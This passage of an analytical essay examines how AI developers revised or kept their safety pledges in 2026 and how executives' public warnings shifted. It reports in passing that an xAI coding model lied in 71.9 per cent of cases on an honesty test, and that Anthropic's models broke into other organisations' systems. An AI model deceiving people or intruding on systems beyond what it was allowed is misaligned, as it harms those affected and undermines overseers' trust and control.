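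Six weeks later Anthropic raised an alarm about Mythos Preview's cyber skills. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the February version of the policy had removed its references to cyber operations. Anthropic had previously kept these under assessment without setting a formal limit. They guess that the company no longer thought cyberattacks likely to cause a catastrophe of the kind the policy covers. Anthropic's main safety policy therefore set no threshold for the danger it publicised most in 2026, and the company withheld the model at its own discretion.

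It is less clear whether Anthropic had announced in advance its conditions for loosening its restrictions. The first version of its policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, allowed it if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, had suggested a similar exception, but wanted any company that used it to tell its board, its staff and the government that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic never invoked its exception. It rewrote the policy when, by its own account, the situation it feared had not arisen.

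Karnofsky answers that invoking the exception would have alarmed nobody, because the evidence of danger was too ambiguous, and would have taught other companies that they could drop such promises when they became inconvenient. But rewriting the policy seems to teach them the same thing. His stronger point is that Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, had also predicted that early risk practices in AI would be "under-explained and under-justified" and that companies would revise them. But a general warning that a policy may change leaves open what would justify changing it.

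Some people had understood the pledge as binding. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that Anthropic's employees told him in almost every conversation that it was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

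The February change doesn't fit the timing argument well. The biologists relaxed their rules because the danger looked smaller, but Anthropic relaxed its own while telling the public that it could no longer rule the danger out. That is weak evidence that the alarm was a trick and much better evidence that companies abandon voluntary pledges when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors. But Anthropic doesn't give in to all pressure. In the same week, it was refusing the Pentagon's demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

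The company also kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could do the work of a large, top-class research team if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will usually judge whether either condition holds. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other cases, and in a further revision by July it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing". Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

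### What other developers did

OpenAI had already allowed itself, in the safety framework it revised in April 2025, to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and then announce the adjustment publicly. OpenAI at least stated this condition in advance, but the condition depends on a competitor's conduct rather than on whether OpenAI's own model is safe.

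According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Elon Musk's xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a standard test of honesty. A week later, the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but it had not mentioned this exception beforehand, and no new test had shown that lying was less dangerous in such a model.

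Customers can add to the pressure to relax restrictions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the government's break with Anthropic. If a company expects a competitor to take the business it refuses, it has a reason to relax a restriction even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

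### The softer tone of spring 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, appealed for calmer talk about AI. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas had consequences. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune report *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, places the appeal just after the attack on Altman's home, in which a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate. The suspect had a manifesto about human extinction. In a separate attack, someone had fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana councilman who supported a data centre. Lehane was asking for less exaggeration both from pessimists and from optimists who promise everyone a house on the beach.

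Executives also changed how they talked about jobs. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* compares their old and new statements. Altman said in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop". In 2026 he told Reuters that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Lehane himself had said in 2025 that it was important to be straight with the groups of workers who might lose their jobs.

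Not all the examples show a retreat. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said early in 2026 that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. He later said he had meant tasks, not jobs, which matches his original wording, though in 2024 he had called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools." Gizmodo also includes Jensen Huang, but he had spent years accusing others of alarmism. The article gives no example of Amodei softening his forecasts.

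In his podcast episode *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026), the Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport suggests three reasons for the change: bankers preparing the companies' share offerings told them to stop frightening customers, executives noticed the polls, and journalists had become more sceptical. He admits that this is speculative, and he names no banker. The State of AI repeats the point about investors but cites Newport for it, so it isn't independent confirmation. If he is right about the bankers, they thought fear would make the shares harder to sell. That would be a commercial reason for relaxing the alarm, but it would also be evidence against the charge that alarm had been good for business.

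Newport doubts that the earlier warnings were calculated. He traces them to a community on the American west coast that had discussed extreme risks since the 2000s, and he thinks the executives "just kept talking the way that every single person they knew was talking". People who talk out of habit may soften their tone for a different audience without having planned either the warnings or the change in tone.

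A simpler explanation for the change on jobs is that the predicted losses had not appeared. Angelo cites a survey of 6,000 executives, published in February, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and American unemployment was 4.3 per cent in March. Altman gave this as his reason, and a forecaster should say so when events contradict his forecast. The change also suited a company whose public image was suffering. Altman would deserve more credit if he had said in 2023 how many jobs he expected to be lost and by when.

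The softening was also mostly about jobs. On cybersecurity, Anthropic had just withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was restricting a security model of its own. In the same month as Newport's podcast, a marketing columnist complained in *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping* (Fast Company Middle East) that the companies seemed to be trying to "out-warn each other". Both writers had good examples, because executives were calming people about unemployment while alarming them about cyberattacks.

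### The alarm of September

In the autumn of 2026, Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down, and Altman, who had been reassuring people about jobs in the spring, agreed with him. If companies raise the alarm early and relax it once it has served its purpose, they should have been quiet by then. Anthropic was about ten weeks from selling shares and had a large business to protect, and The State of AI had predicted in June that executives would replace talk of extinction with talk of reliability. Amodei repeated his warnings on the day the shares began trading.

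Proponents could repair the argument by saying that each new model starts the cycle again. Claims about the latest abilities are always hard to check, and the public has never experienced them, so companies always get a new early period in which to raise the alarm. This version is more plausible, but it would fit almost any sequence of warnings and reassurances. To be useful, it would have to predict when the companies will stay quiet. Alarm used as a tool should cluster around product launches, share sales and votes on legislation, while alarm that responds to evidence should follow incidents and test results, including incidents that embarrass the company raising it.

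The September warnings followed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's admission that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both were new and unflattering evidence. But the warnings also came before a share offering and with a request for a change in the law, so their timing alone could reflect either real concern or self-interest. The companies also tightened their own restrictions, which is more informative. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release, and in November Anthropic delayed work on its next model, nine months after dropping a pledge that might have required the delay. A company that had no further use for alarm would have had no reason to restrict itself again unless it feared regulators or lawsuits, as both companies had reason to by then.

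How those pauses end will be better evidence than how they began. OpenAI said in advance that resuming would depend on its confidence in additional safeguards, but it did not say which safeguards or how confident it had to be, and it alone decides whether it has met that condition. An outsider judging its decision to resume would need to know which tests the agents had passed, whether OpenAI had chosen those tests before seeing the results, and what its competitors had released in the meantime.
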